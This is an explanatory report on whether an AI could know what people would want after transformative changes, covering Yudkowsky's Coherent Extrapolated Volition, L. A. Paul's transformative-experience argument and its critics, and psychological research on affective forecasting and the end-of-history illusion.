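# Can an AI Know What People Would Want After Changes That Transform Them?

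## What does it mean to ask what a person would want after changing?

Preference extrapolation means working out what a person would want under conditions that do not now hold, such as better information or longer reflection. People do it when they choose a present for someone, and families do it when they make medical decisions for a relative who cannot. Some philosophers define a person's good as what that person would want under such conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes a scheme, known as CEV, in which a superintelligent AI acts on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. Extrapolating very far is difficult because people who learn more and live longer may come to care about different things. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out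 that an assistant which learns only from a user's past preferences gives no weight to the user's future selves. An assistant that tries instead to serve the person the user will become has to choose among several possible people, and its help may determine which of them the user becomes.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky introduced the idea with an example in which a man called Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A and B. Fred guesses that it is in A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in B, so doing what he asks would not help him. Yudkowsky calls the request for A Fred's "decision" and uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants B.

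Yudkowsky gives four descriptions of what went wrong. Fred will be disappointed when he opens A and would have been happier with B. If he takes A, he will later wish he had taken B, but if he takes B, he will be satisfied. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along. And if he had known one fact, he would have picked B. These descriptions appeal, in order, to Fred's feelings, his later judgement, his present aim and his informed choice. We don't need to choose among them here because all four lead to box B. A helper can also check this by opening both boxes, and Fred will immediately ask for B instead.

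Suppose Fred thinks the diamond is 70 per cent likely to be in box A and 30 per cent likely to be in box B, and that he assigns a utility of 1 to the diamond and 0 to an empty box. The expected utility of a choice is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, so it is 0.7 for box A and 0.3 for box B. When the boxes are opened and the diamond is in B, the probabilities change to 0 for A and 1 for B, which reverses the ranking. Fred's utilities stay the same, so he still wants what he wanted before.

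Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, call this a derived change of preference. In their example, a person indifferent between two lottery tickets comes to want the left-hand one on learning that it will win. A fundamental change, by contrast, alters a preference that rests on no other preference, and in the notation above the utilities themselves would shift. Information can cause fundamental changes too. Suppose an outgoing person receives a letter reporting the death of someone they love, and loses the taste for company. The letter is accurate, but it has changed the person without correcting any mistake about parties. So an extrapolation that only adds true beliefs can still produce someone with different aims.

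Some economists would deny that people's fundamental preferences change. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that underlying tastes are stable, and that the heroin user and the follower of fashion pursue fixed goods (euphoria, social distinction) by changing means. On the same reasoning, a man who never cared for children but dotes on his own had always wanted something, perhaps closeness, and has discovered that his children provide it. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that fitting a stable-preference model to someone's behaviour does not show that the model is true, since many models will fit. Such a model is also hard to use before the child arrives, because somebody has to say what the underlying good is, and guessing independence instead of closeness would reverse the prediction about whether the man would want a child.

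### When the aim itself changes

Yudkowsky knew that the box example was an easy case. In his next version, Fred is a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of artificial intelligence, and he is asked what the code of a safe AI should look like. Fred would need years of schooling to answer. Different schooling would produce different Freds, who would write different code, and Yudkowsky asks whether today's Fred would recognise any of them. He uses the word "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as he is now, and for Fred's wish for box B that distance is very short.

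How far an extrapolation goes depends on its idealisation, the set of improvements in knowledge, reasoning or character that it imagines. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) lists candidates including full information, vivid acquaintance with the facts, consistency, more willpower, more empathy, and the removal of biases or disowned desires. Fred needed only one fact, but several of these improvements would change his character.

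In a 2014 book, the philosopher L. A. Paul used the term "transformative experience" for an experience that changes a person both epistemically and personally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains both kinds of change. The epistemic change is learning what something is like, which the person could not have known without going through it. The personal change is a change in core preferences, life goals and how the person engages with the world. A first taste of Vegemite probably has only the epistemic effect, as does a first taste of durian, the example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Paul's main example of an experience with both effects is becoming a parent, and Paul argues that the usual methods of rational choice don't work for such decisions.

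In this report, "earlier self" and "later self" mean the same person before and after a transformative change, described by the values they hold at each time. These terms are neutral on personal identity, meaning whether someone is literally the same person after the change.

Path dependence means ending up with different values because the same experiences or arguments came in a different order or by a different route. In Carlsmith's example, someone meets Suzy, an admirer of the Stoics, follows her to Delaware for her medical training, and ends up reading Seneca among libertarians. Had they met someone else, they would have read different books. Carlsmith doubts that an idealisation would remove path dependence by eventually giving the person every book and every experience, because the order could still determine where the person ends up.

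### A woman deciding whether to have a child

A woman is deciding whether to have a child. She rates life with a child and life without one, each out of 10. The ratings below are fictional, and they depend on when she gives them and what she has done by then.

| When she gives the rating | Life as a parent | Childless life |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 4 | 6 |
| Later, if she has become a parent | 9 | 2 |
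| Later, if she has stayed childless | 3 | 8 |

Today she leans towards remaining childless by two points. If she has a child, she will come to rate parenthood seven points above childlessness. If she does not, she will come to rate childlessness five points above parenthood. Neither path leaves her as she is, because declining to have a child changes her too. A procedure or change is self-ratifying if it produces a judge who approves of it, as both of her paths do.

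Yudkowsky uses the word "muddle" for the opposite pattern, in which someone doesn't want a banana if you give them one but complains indignantly if you withhold it. This woman will be pleased whatever she chooses, so knowing that she will be pleased gives her no guidance.

Something like this happens in real life. In *Big Decisions*, Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) writes that she had heard of a man who hesitated to have children because he feared becoming the "boring type", as all his friends had when they became parents. He eventually had a child, became boring as he had foreseen, and was happy. According to a post on OUPblog, the Oxford University Press blog, this can happen because becoming a parent may make someone value being a parent so much more that it outweighs hardships it did not outweigh before.

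The ratings in the table are more consistent than a real person's would be. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews many experiments in which stated preferences shift with the framing of a question, or with whether people choose, rate or price the same options. A real woman's rating might be 6 on Monday and 5 on Tuesday. The example leaves out that noise to isolate the disagreement that would persist even if every rating were exact.

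With Fred, the four descriptions of his mistake all pointed to one box. For the woman they scatter:

- Her present aim favours the childless life.
- Her later judgement favours whichever life she has led.
- Her feelings would favour parenthood by a point, 9 against 8, provided that her two later selves use the scale in the same way, and nothing in the table guarantees that.
- Her informed choice depends on what counts as informing her. She can read the table this afternoon, but if Paul is right, learning what parenthood is like means becoming a parent, and by then she is a different judge.

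### Prediction, authority and whether there is one answer

When someone casually tells a friend, "You'd want children if you knew what it was like," they make three claims, and each needs its own defence. They predict what she would want, imply that this predicted want should matter to her now, and assume that there is only one such want to predict.

Whether anyone can predict what the later self will want is a question of fact, and in principle somebody can check the answer. A friend could forecast that a woman will rate parenthood at 9, then ask her five years after she has the child. But because she lives only one of the two lives, the friend can't test a forecast of how she would have rated life without the child. People who didn't have children provide some evidence about that life, to the extent that they resemble her.

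*Do those wants have authority over the earlier self?* Even if the forecasts are perfect, the woman still has to decide whether the 9 she would give later should influence her choice today, when she gives a 4. Ullmann-Margalit's anxious father correctly predicted what he would turn into and disliked the prospect, but being right did not tell him whether to go ahead. Of the judgement that he chose well, Ullmann-Margalit asks, "Who is answering, and on whose behalf?" The issue is more acute when someone else makes the choice. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, sets out to mark the limits of a tempting defence of such choices, which is that the other person will be glad of them later.

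There may be no single answer to what a person would want after changing. Even if people should obey their later selves, the woman has two possible later selves, and they disagree. More research into her psychology would not settle the disagreement, because the table already assumes complete knowledge of how she would rate each life. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, finds the same difficulty in theories that define what a person ought to do by the attitudes of an idealised self, because idealising produces too many ideal selves to give a determinate answer.

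*Decisions about Decisions*, a book on practical reasoning, suggests avoiding the problem by setting preferences aside. When a person's preferences would depend on which option they chose, it recommends asking which option would make their life better. That may well be the right approach for someone facing the decision. But it raises the question of what welfare is, as the book acknowledges, and a standard based on pleasure could favour a different life from one based on purpose.

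A confident answer to one of the three questions does little to answer the others. For example, someone can believe they should completely obey their older, wiser self while having no idea what that self will say.

### Outcomes picked by construction

A procedure can return an answer even when the facts about a person leave the question open. An answer is an "outcome picked by construction" when a designer's choice determines it and facts about the person do not. The designer might choose which self to consult, the order in which to present experiences, what weights to use, or what happens by default. We can test for this by holding the person fixed, varying the designer's choice, and seeing whether the answer changes.

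In the table, the answer depends on which of the woman's selves the procedure consults, even though the numbers stay the same. If it consults her as she is today, the answer is "childless", by 6 to 4. If it consults her as she would be after some years of motherhood, the answer is "parent", by 9 to 2. If it consults her as she would be after the same number of years without a child, the answer is "childless" again, by 8 to 3. A default can also decide the answer. The rule "if the selves disagree, leave things as they are" chooses childlessness for her, even if its designer considers it modest, because she stays childless if nothing changes.

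Fred says B whether we ask him after he has looked inside both boxes, after he has opened A and found nothing, or after he has opened B. He would say A if his preferences were different, for example if he disliked diamonds and wanted an empty box. This is the pattern we should expect from a procedure that tells us something about the person.

The test proves little if the designer tried only near-identical variations, even when the verdict stays the same. A change in the verdict doesn't always count against the procedure either, because the choice that changed it may be the person's to make. If the woman asks for today's ratings to decide the matter, a procedure that uses them is following her instruction.

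The designer's influence is harder to notice when it comes through the choice of idealisation. Carlsmith argues that once an idealisation includes more than full information, such as empathy or calm judgement, specifying it requires value judgements that the facts do not settle. For example, a designer who makes the woman more patient and tender before asking her about children has already partly decided her answer.

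## Can anyone know beforehand what a transformed person will value?

The example of the woman deciding whether to have a child included a table of how she would later rate each life. In real life she would have to find out those ratings somehow. L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* argues that she can't do this by imagining what each life would be like, which is how most people try. Most of the philosophers who have replied to Paul think there are other ways, and an AI could use some of them.

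### Paul's argument

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, builds the argument in four steps:

1. Choosing rationally means picking the option with the highest expected utility, and for that a person needs at least a rough value for each possible outcome.
2. When people decide in the usual way whether to have a child, the value of each outcome depends largely on what it would be like for them to live it.
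3. Nobody can know what it is like to have a child of their own before having one.
4. So a childless person cannot give parenthood a value, even roughly, and a choice that relies on such a value is not rational.

The durian, a strong-smelling fruit, illustrates the third step. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Paul's book quotes people who say that it smells like dead rats and that everyone either loves or despises it. Someone who has read this still doesn't know what durian tastes like or whether they will love it. Paul also uses Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour. Mary learns what seeing red is like when she first sees it. Beforehand, she can't tell whether it will delight or frighten her, and even if she knew it would frighten her, she wouldn't know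 how intensely.

Paul thinks that a childless person is in Mary's position. Looking after a niece doesn't involve pregnancy, birth, the hormonal changes that new parents go through, or holding one's own newborn. A parent's later feelings and desires depend on what these experiences are like, so a childless person can't foresee them either. A woman who guesses that she would love parenthood, or who stays childless because she imagines that she would hate it, may be right, but Paul counts that as luck. The woman in the example rates parenthood at 4 today. If she got that number by picturing herself as a mother, Paul would say that it was unjustified.

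Some philosophers deny that parenthood is so unlike other experiences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Harman suggests that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like, and Amy Kind suggests that someone with a good imagination can start from babysitting and gradually imagine being a parent. Paul replied to Harman that if the earlier experience was similar enough, parenthood would not be transformative for that person. This reply protects Paul's argument but leaves open how many people the argument applies to.

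The conclusion also concerns only how people reach a decision. In the abstract of the draft *Is our ordinary way of choosing to have children rational?*, Paul (2012) says that decision theory can handle the problem if people change how they decide. In *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, Pettigrew (2017) imagines someone who takes an umbrella only because Mary Poppins would, on a day when taking it happens to maximise expected utility. Some decision theorists would call this choice rational because they assess only what the person chose. Paul's argument is a problem for people who want to decide by weighing values they know, but not for these theorists.

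People facing a transformative choice could try a rule such as maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad and needs no probabilities. But they would still have to know how bad each outcome is. Paul notes that a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can use maximin to choose steak over a strange seafood dish because the diner has eaten good and bad meals before. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite, or anything like it, can't use the rule to decide whether to try it.

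### Spreading probabilities over the unknown values

In reply, Richard Pettigrew treats ignorance of one's later values like ignorance of the weather. Pettigrew's *Transformative experience and decision theory* suggests listing the values that parenthood might turn out to have and giving each a probability. A later paper works through an example in which someone is deciding whether to apply to adopt a child. In the example, parents fall into three groups, and the applicant takes each group's share of parents as the probability of joining that group.

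| Value of being a parent | Probability | Value × probability |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | 30% | −3.6 |
| 3 | 60% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.0 |
| **Expected value** | | **−0.8** |

If the application is certain to succeed and the applicant rates not applying at 0, they should not apply. They can work this out without any idea of what being a parent is like.

Paul considers a similar move, replacing the outcome "eating Vegemite" with two outcomes, "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting". She answers that these descriptions leave out how intense the pleasure or disgust would be. Pettigrew's version avoids this problem because it uses numbers instead of adjectives, and choices can give the numbers their meaning. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, explains the standard method for doing this. The best outcome is assigned a utility of 10 and the worst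 0. If someone is indifferent between a third outcome and a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 25 per cent chance of the worst, the third outcome has a utility of 7.5. A parent could place parenthood on a scale like this, and a childless person could understand the answer.

Randell thinks that measuring value by people's willingness to gamble misstates the value of some transformative experiences. The risk of turning into someone else may be part of what makes a change worth choosing, just as danger is part of what mountaineers value in a climb. If Randell is right, some of Pettigrew's numbers could be inaccurate, but it still wouldn't follow that a person facing the choice has no rational way to arrive at a number.

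Finding the probabilities is harder. In the adoption example, a modest error about how many people regret becoming parents would reverse the advice. If 24 per cent of parents were in the unhappiest group instead of 30 per cent, and the other 6 per cent were in the middle group, the expected value would rise to 0.1 and the applicant should apply.

### Learning from people who have made the change

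The obvious source of probabilities is how other people have valued the experience. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, separate knowing what an experience is like from estimating how valuable it is. Most of us don't know what a year of solitary confinement is like, but we can judge that it would be very bad. They imagine a funfair with a free "Mystery Closet" that gives visitors an experience almost none of them has had before. Thousands of people have tried it, and all of them valued it greatly. Mary can rationally go in without knowing what will happen to her. If half of those who try durian quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating, Mary should put her chance of enjoying it at 50 per cent, and whether she tries it can depend on her attitude to risk.

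Paul may be right that no amount of testimony can teach someone what parenthood is like, but the Mystery Closet doesn't depend on anyone learning this. Her doubts about the evidence are more serious. She calls parents "lucky" if their lives are better than they would have been without a child, and "unlucky" if they are worse. If lucky parents greatly outnumbered unlucky ones, and most childless people were missing out, a person could decide by the odds. But in the studies that Paul reviewed, parents with children at home reported lower average life satisfaction than people without children, and parents whose children had left home were about as satisfied as people who had never had any. Another study found higher satisfaction among fathers but not mothers. Paul described the findings as mixed, and they are now more than a decade old. Even newer surveys couldn't count lucky parents directly,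 because no parent has also lived the life they would have had without a child.

Paul would object even if the data were excellent. She imagines Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy, deciding against one purely because the statistics favour childlessness, and she finds this bizarre. In a passage from her 2014 book, quoted by Pettigrew, she warns of a future determined by "Big Data or Big Morality" instead of by personal deliberation. She worries about authenticity, which roughly requires that a choice be the person's own and come from their own point of view.

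Pettigrew replies that people who consult such data are trying to find out about themselves. Suppose 70 per cent of parents in a survey assign parenthood a high utility and 30 per cent a low one. A reader might reasonably think they have a 70 per cent chance of valuing it highly. If they then learned that the respondents' values differed drastically from theirs in every other part of life, they would drop the figure, which someone who merely wanted to follow the majority would have no reason to do. This reply seems right, and it also applies to Sally. Her lifelong wish for a child is evidence about how she would respond to having one, so a forecast about her is poor if it ignores that wish.

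Paul (2019) has since conceded, in *Reply to Symposiasts*, that expert advice can supply the missing information about value. Villiger (2024) explains in the review *Transformative Experience* that Paul also allows an exception to the demand for authenticity. When scientists can predict very accurately how good or bad an experience would be for someone, that person can rely on the prediction and still choose authentically. Villiger's example is refusing heroin. The remaining dispute is therefore mostly about cases such as parenthood, where the evidence is less one-sided.

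### Reasons that don't depend on what it is like

Another reply comes from Reuter and Messerli (2018), who in *Transformative decisions* reject the premise that the quality of the experience plays the central role in decisions like these. *Choosing to be changed* takes a similar view and gives the example of Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is considering aid work in Syria. Julia can't know what the work will be like or how it will change her. But she values being a doctor and helping people in need, and this gives her a reason to go regardless of how it feels when she gets there.

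Paul accepts that such reasons exist, and notes that people once had children because they needed an heir or more hands on the farm. She replies that the unknown experience might be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else. It might, but people have to weigh that possibility like any other. If Julia thinks there is a small chance that Syria would be unbearable, she can assign that outcome a large negative value and a small probability, as the adoption applicant did.

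Even if this reply shows that Julia can choose rationally, it doesn't help with preference extrapolation, because her commitments don't show what she will value later. They give her a reason to go now, but after two years in a war zone she might no longer value being a doctor.

### Choosing to find out

Paul proposes that people ask whether they want to discover the new life, instead of how good it would feel. She calls this choosing for "revelation". *Choosing to be changed* quotes her 2014 book, in which a person who chooses this way has a child "in order to discover who you'll become". A person who declines prefers not to find out. In the 2019 reply, Paul describes the choice as one about what kind of self to be, and says that someone may reasonably keep their present life even if experts correctly predict that they would be happier as a parent.

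Villiger reports that few philosophers accepted this proposal, and gives three objections:

- If an unknown experience can swamp other values, it should be able to swamp the value of discovery too.
- The value of discovery is hard to classify. If it comes from how discovering feels, then the person can't know it beforehand. If it doesn't, it is one more consideration of the kind that Paul thought insufficient.
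- The proposal doesn't help someone choose between two transformative options.

The last objection matters for the woman in the example because staying childless would change her too. Both lives offer her a discovery, so a general taste for discovery doesn't favour either. She could still want to discover one more than the other, but she would need a reason, which would probably come from what she already cares about.

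The proposal does have the practical advantage that an AI would not need to forecast anything. Whether the woman wants to find out who she would become is a fact about her now, so the AI could ask her.

### A predictor that doesn't need to imagine

Paul's argument is about what people can learn by imagining their own futures. An AI could predict how a woman would rate parenthood without knowing what parenthood is like, just as a doctor who has never had a migraine can predict which drug will relieve one. It could use Pettigrew's method with better probabilities. If it had records of what 100,000 people valued before they had children and how they rated life as parents five years later, it could find those who most resembled her and report that, say, 60 per cent of them rated parenthood at 8 or more.

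Two remarks in Paul's 2015 article suggest that she would accept this in principle. In a footnote, she grants that Mary, who has a completed science, might be able to work out which beliefs and desires seeing red would cause in her. Paul sets the possibility aside because ordinary people have no such science. She also says that if you had a perfect physical duplicate who became a parent and then told you what values to assign, you could use decision theory after all. She dismisses this as science fiction. People who closely resemble the woman can provide the same kind of evidence as a duplicate, though it is weaker.

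Paul suspects that more evidence will help only up to a point. To know which group you would end up in, she says, you need self-knowledge that you can't have before the experience. How much this limits an AI depends on whether the relevant differences between people show up beforehand. If nothing distinguishes a future happy parent from a future unhappy one until the baby arrives, no predictor can tell them apart, and the best it can do is report the odds. But if the differences show earlier in how people spend their time or treat their friends, a predictor could use them even when the people themselves don't see their significance. The accuracy of such forecasts is an empirical question, as is the accuracy of affective forecasting, in which people predict their own feelings.

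### Where outside prediction runs out

The first person to undergo a new kind of change has no data about other people to draw on. In the example that opens Paul's book, the choice of whether to become a vampire, one can at least ask the existing vampires. Without records, the adoption applicant would have no grounds for estimating 30 per cent instead of 3, and the expected value could fall anywhere between −12 and 10. Even that range would be a guess, since a new experience might be better or worse than anything on the list. Villiger notes that some decision theorists see this as part of a wider problem called awareness growth, in which the set of outcomes a person can conceive of expands.

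Many of the changes that Yudkowsky's CEV imagines have never happened to anyone, such as thinking a thousand times faster or living through several extra centuries of moral argument. An AI could extrapolate from smaller changes, or from a theory of how minds develop, but it would have no real cases to check the result against.

Prediction is also less reliable for people who are unlike those in the data. The philosopher Sarah Moss makes this objection to Pettigrew's reply. In her example, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, half of those who experience childbirth call it miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one would be wrong to put her own chances at 50 per cent. Moss argues that a woman who can't rule out belonging to some group with different odds doesn't know what her chances are.

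Pettigrew objects that this problem isn't unique to transformative experiences. A doctor whose drug cured 98 per cent of trial patients also can't be sure that the next patient resembles them. He is right, and an AI with detailed records could reduce the problem by comparing narrower groups. But narrower groups contain fewer people, and it may be hard to tell which traits matter. Records can also mislead when people chose the experience. If most of the parents in the records wanted children, their happiness is weak evidence about a woman who has never wanted any, and whose values parenthood would change the most.

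Even with a perfect forecast of what they will value, a person would not know what the new experience is like. Paul imagines telling a man who has been blind from birth that green will be his favourite colour if he gains his sight. He now knows that he will prefer green, but not what green looks like or why he will prefer it. This matters when a change has serious drawbacks. The operation may strain his relationships and make it harder for him to get around, and he has to decide whether sight is worth it. He may learn from the forecast that he will think so, but he still has to decide without knowing what it is like to see.

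The gap also affects an AI that has learned only to predict ratings. Suppose it correctly predicts that two women will each rate parenthood at 9. One will discover a kind of love that she would always have valued if she could have imagined it. The other will lose touch with her friends and give up her work, and will rate parenthood highly because she has stopped caring about the alternatives. To tell these cases apart, the AI would have to predict which of the women's values will change and why. Someone would still have to decide which of these changes make the later rating trustworthy.

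## How well do people predict their own reactions to large changes?

Psychologists study affective forecasting by asking people how an event will make them feel, then comparing their predictions with how they rate their feelings afterward. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) lists four parts of such a forecast: whether the feeling will be pleasant, which emotion it will be, how strong it will be and how long it will last. People usually predict correctly whether a feeling will be pleasant, but they often misjudge its strength and duration. Most of this research measures happiness rather than values, so it is only indirect evidence about whether a woman can foresee that she will come to rate parenthood at 9.

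### Break-ups, tenure and a lost election

In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked students at the University of Texas at Austin to rate their general happiness from 1 to 7. The 194 students who had never been through a break-up averaged 5.27 and predicted that they would average 3.89 two months after one. But the 36 students whose relationships had ended within the past two months averaged 5.42. Students predicted the effect of a new relationship more accurately. Single students expected to average 5.79 six months into a relationship, and students who had been in one for six months or less averaged 5.91.

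The same researchers then asked 33 assistant professors how happy they would be if they did or didn't get tenure, a permanent academic post. The researchers compared these forecasts with the happiness of 67 people who had already received a tenure decision.

| Outcome and time since the decision | Forecast happiness | Actual happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Got tenure, up to 5 years ago | 5.90 | 5.24 |
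| Didn't get tenure, up to 5 years ago | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Got tenure, 6–10 years ago | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Didn't get tenure, 6–10 years ago | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The assistant professors expected to recover eventually if they didn't get tenure, and they were right about how happy they would be after six to ten years. They were wrong about the early years, but the evidence for this is weak because only seven respondents had missed out on tenure in the previous five years.

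Both studies compared one group's forecasts with another group's experiences. Students who break up may care less about relationships than students who never have, and professors who dread losing their jobs may work hardest to keep them. To avoid this problem, Gilbert and colleagues followed the same people over time. They recruited 57 voters outside a polling station during the 1994 election for governor of Texas and reached 25 of them by phone a month later. Supporters of Ann Richards, who lost to George Bush, had predicted that a defeat would leave their happiness at 4.07, but it was 5.33, slightly above the 5.00 they had reported on election day. Bush's supporters were about as happy as they had expected to be.

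### Focusing on one event and forgetting that people cope

Gilbert and colleagues considered six explanations for these errors, and two have been especially influential. One is focalism, thinking about a single event and neglecting everything else that will be going on. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of football fans who imagine how they will feel after a big win and forget the deadlines, car repairs and visits from friends that will also affect their mood.

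The other explanation is immune neglect. People have many ways to make bad news hurt less, such as deciding that an ex-partner was never right for them. Gilbert and colleagues call these the "psychological immune system", and argue that people overlook them when forecasting because they are mostly unconscious. Focalism should make people exaggerate the effects of both good and bad events, but immune neglect should affect only forecasts about bad ones. In the three studies above, the average error was much larger for bad events (a correlation of about 0.4) than for good ones (about 0.1 or less). The researchers caution that this isn't conclusive, since a loss may simply seem bigger than the corresponding gain.

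They therefore tested immune neglect in the laboratory. In one experiment, students received unflattering feedback about their personalities, supposedly from either a computer program or a team of skilled clinicians. A computer program is easier to dismiss, so its criticism should be easier to get over. But people who only predicted their reactions expected to feel equally bad in both cases.

Immune neglect matters for preference extrapolation because people may cope by changing their opinions. Before the Texas election, Richards's supporters rated Bush as a prospective governor at 2.93 out of 7 and predicted they would give the same rating if he won. A month after his victory, they gave him 3.60. Bush hadn't yet taken office, so nothing he did as governor could explain the improvement. The voters had failed to predict a change in their opinion of Bush as well as in their mood.

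### Did people misunderstand the question?

In a typical forecasting experiment, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time afterwards. Later, the researchers ask them how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that people take the first question to mean how they will feel when thinking about the event. If so, the prediction and the later report are about different things.

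Three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election, researchers asked 394 students who favoured either Barack Obama or John McCain how happy they would be if Obama won. McCain's supporters predicted about 3 on a scale from 1 to 9. After Obama won, some students rated their happiness in general and others rated their happiness about the result. McCain supporters who rated their happiness in general were much happier than they had predicted, by 1.44 standard deviations, but the forecasts of those who rated their happiness about the result were almost exactly right. Among all the students, forecasts correlated at 0.89 with later happiness about the result and only 0.30 with later happiness in general.

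In another survey, Levine and colleagues asked students to predict their general happiness after an election, then asked how they had understood the question. Three-quarters said they thought it was about how they would feel when the result came to mind. Clarifying the question also made forecasts less extreme. Students who imagined getting a disappointing exam grade predicted a general happiness of 4.33 out of 9, while those who first answered a separate question about their feelings towards the grade predicted 5.14.

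The researchers also combined 84 earlier studies, which had 9,870 participants in total. People overestimated their emotions by an average of 0.80 standard deviations when they were asked, some time after the event, how they felt in general. The average was 0.37 when the delayed question mentioned the event, and about zero when the question mentioned the event and came immediately after it.

Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert objected in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the analysis left out contrary studies, misclassified others and combined conditions designed to have opposite effects. With their corrections, the error for delayed questions about the event rose from 0.37 to 0.53, and the error for immediate ones rose from zero to 0.35 or 0.50, depending on which studies they included. Levine, Lench and colleagues replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both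 Dead and Alive* (2013) that Wilson and Gilbert had recoded studies selectively, and that general questions asked after a delay still produced the largest errors.

They also ran a new experiment in which people read a summary of an article about a child's death and predicted how bad reading the whole article would make them feel. Their predictions averaged 4.92 on a 9-point scale. People who read the whole article reported 4.33 if asked immediately, but only 2.93 after watching a neutral video for two minutes. So people can predict fairly accurately how bad something will feel while they are thinking about it, and still be wrong about how long they will keep thinking about it.

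The two sides agree that people overestimate how much events will affect their general happiness. Their disagreement matters here because a mother who rates parenthood out of 10 is thinking about parenthood, so a forecast of her rating might be more accurate than a forecast of her mood on an ordinary day. But students already know what it is like to get a bad grade or see their candidate lose, which may be why they could predict their feelings so well. If Paul is right, a childless woman has no comparable experience to draw on.

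New evidence suggests that people forecast their emotions in daily life better than earlier evidence implied. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) asked 209 adults each evening to predict their emotions for the next day on scales from 0 to 100. People overestimated their positive feelings by two or three points. They overestimated their negative feelings by about six points compared with ratings they gave during the day, but not compared with what they remembered that evening. They also tended to feel better than usual on days when they had expected to. Forecasts for the whole week were less accurate and overestimated negative feelings by 16 points compared with ratings made in the moment. The study did not test forecasts about large changes such as becoming a parent or losing a limb, but its results make it hard to argue that people are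 generally ignorant of their own emotions.

### Adapting to disability, bereavement and parenthood

In panel studies, researchers interview the same people repeatedly, so they can compare how satisfied people were before and after a major change. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) used twenty waves of a German panel. The results were consistent with complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, the death of a spouse and the birth of a child, meaning that average life satisfaction eventually returned to its earlier level. Men who became unemployed showed little sign of adapting.

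People seem to adapt only partly to disability. Richard Lucas (2007) followed 679 people in Germany and 272 in Britain who developed a long-term disability. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little in the following years. But Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008) estimated from British data that people recover about half of the loss after a moderate disability and about a third after a severe one. Even by these estimates, someone who predicted that a severe disability would permanently reduce their satisfaction would usually be right.

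These are averages, so some people will have recovered fully and others not at all. The studies also don't show whether people's values changed. A man may rate his life 7 out of 10 before having a child because of his career, and 7 again afterward because of his daughter. His rating would be the same even though he had come to care about different things.

Healthy people tend to rate illnesses as worse than patients do. *Whose Quality of Life?* (Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson, 2003) cites a study in which the public valued life on kidney dialysis at 0.39 and dialysis patients valued it at 0.56, on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is perfect health. Riis and colleagues (2005) had dialysis patients and healthy people report their moods at random moments for a week. The two groups' moods were similar, although the healthy people had expected to be much less happy on dialysis.

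The mood reports suggest that healthy people overestimate how miserable dialysis patients are. But the valuations of 0.39 and 0.56 could also differ for other reasons. Patients may be thinking of other patients who are worse off, or may have stopped caring about activities they can no longer do.

### Do people expect their values to change?

In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 to rate the importance of ten values, such as success, security and hedonism. Some then gave the ratings they would have given ten years earlier, and others predicted the ratings they would give ten years later. The researchers compared each age group's predictions with the memories of people ten years older, for example 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' memories. The younger people expected less change than the older people recalled. The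 gap shrank with age but was still present among people over 50.

One possible explanation is that people know they will change but not how. Suppose someone thinks that security is equally likely to become two points more important to them or two points less. Their best single prediction is no change, even though they are sure they will change by two points. To address this, Quoidbach and colleagues asked 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they would change. People still expected less change than others reported, although this question was not specifically about values.

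The study had no records of what its participants had valued ten years earlier, and Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, criticised it for relying on memory. The researchers had partly anticipated this objection by using a separate panel of 3,808 adults who took a personality test twice, roughly a decade apart. The panel's two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.52, where a higher correlation means less change. In the main study, the corresponding figure was 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change. This suggests that people remember change accurately and predict too little of it. But the check covered only personality, so it doesn't show how accurately people remember their old values.

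In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) avoided relying on memory by measuring the values and personalities of 155 students twice, a year apart, and of 203 graduating students twice, four months apart. On average, the students changed more than they had predicted. They were especially bad at predicting declines in traits and values that most people would like to increase. In the group tested a year apart, students whose personality scores fell by an average of 12 points out of 100 had predicted a rise of nearly 4.

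Some of this apparent change was probably noise, since people's ratings vary a little from day to day even when their values don't. A prediction made in the same sitting as the first rating is less affected by this noise. Molouki and colleagues used two personality questionnaires, and the more reliable one was the only measure that didn't show the general pattern of underestimated change. This suggests that the size of the illusion depends on how well researchers measure change, though it isn't enough to dismiss the illusion.

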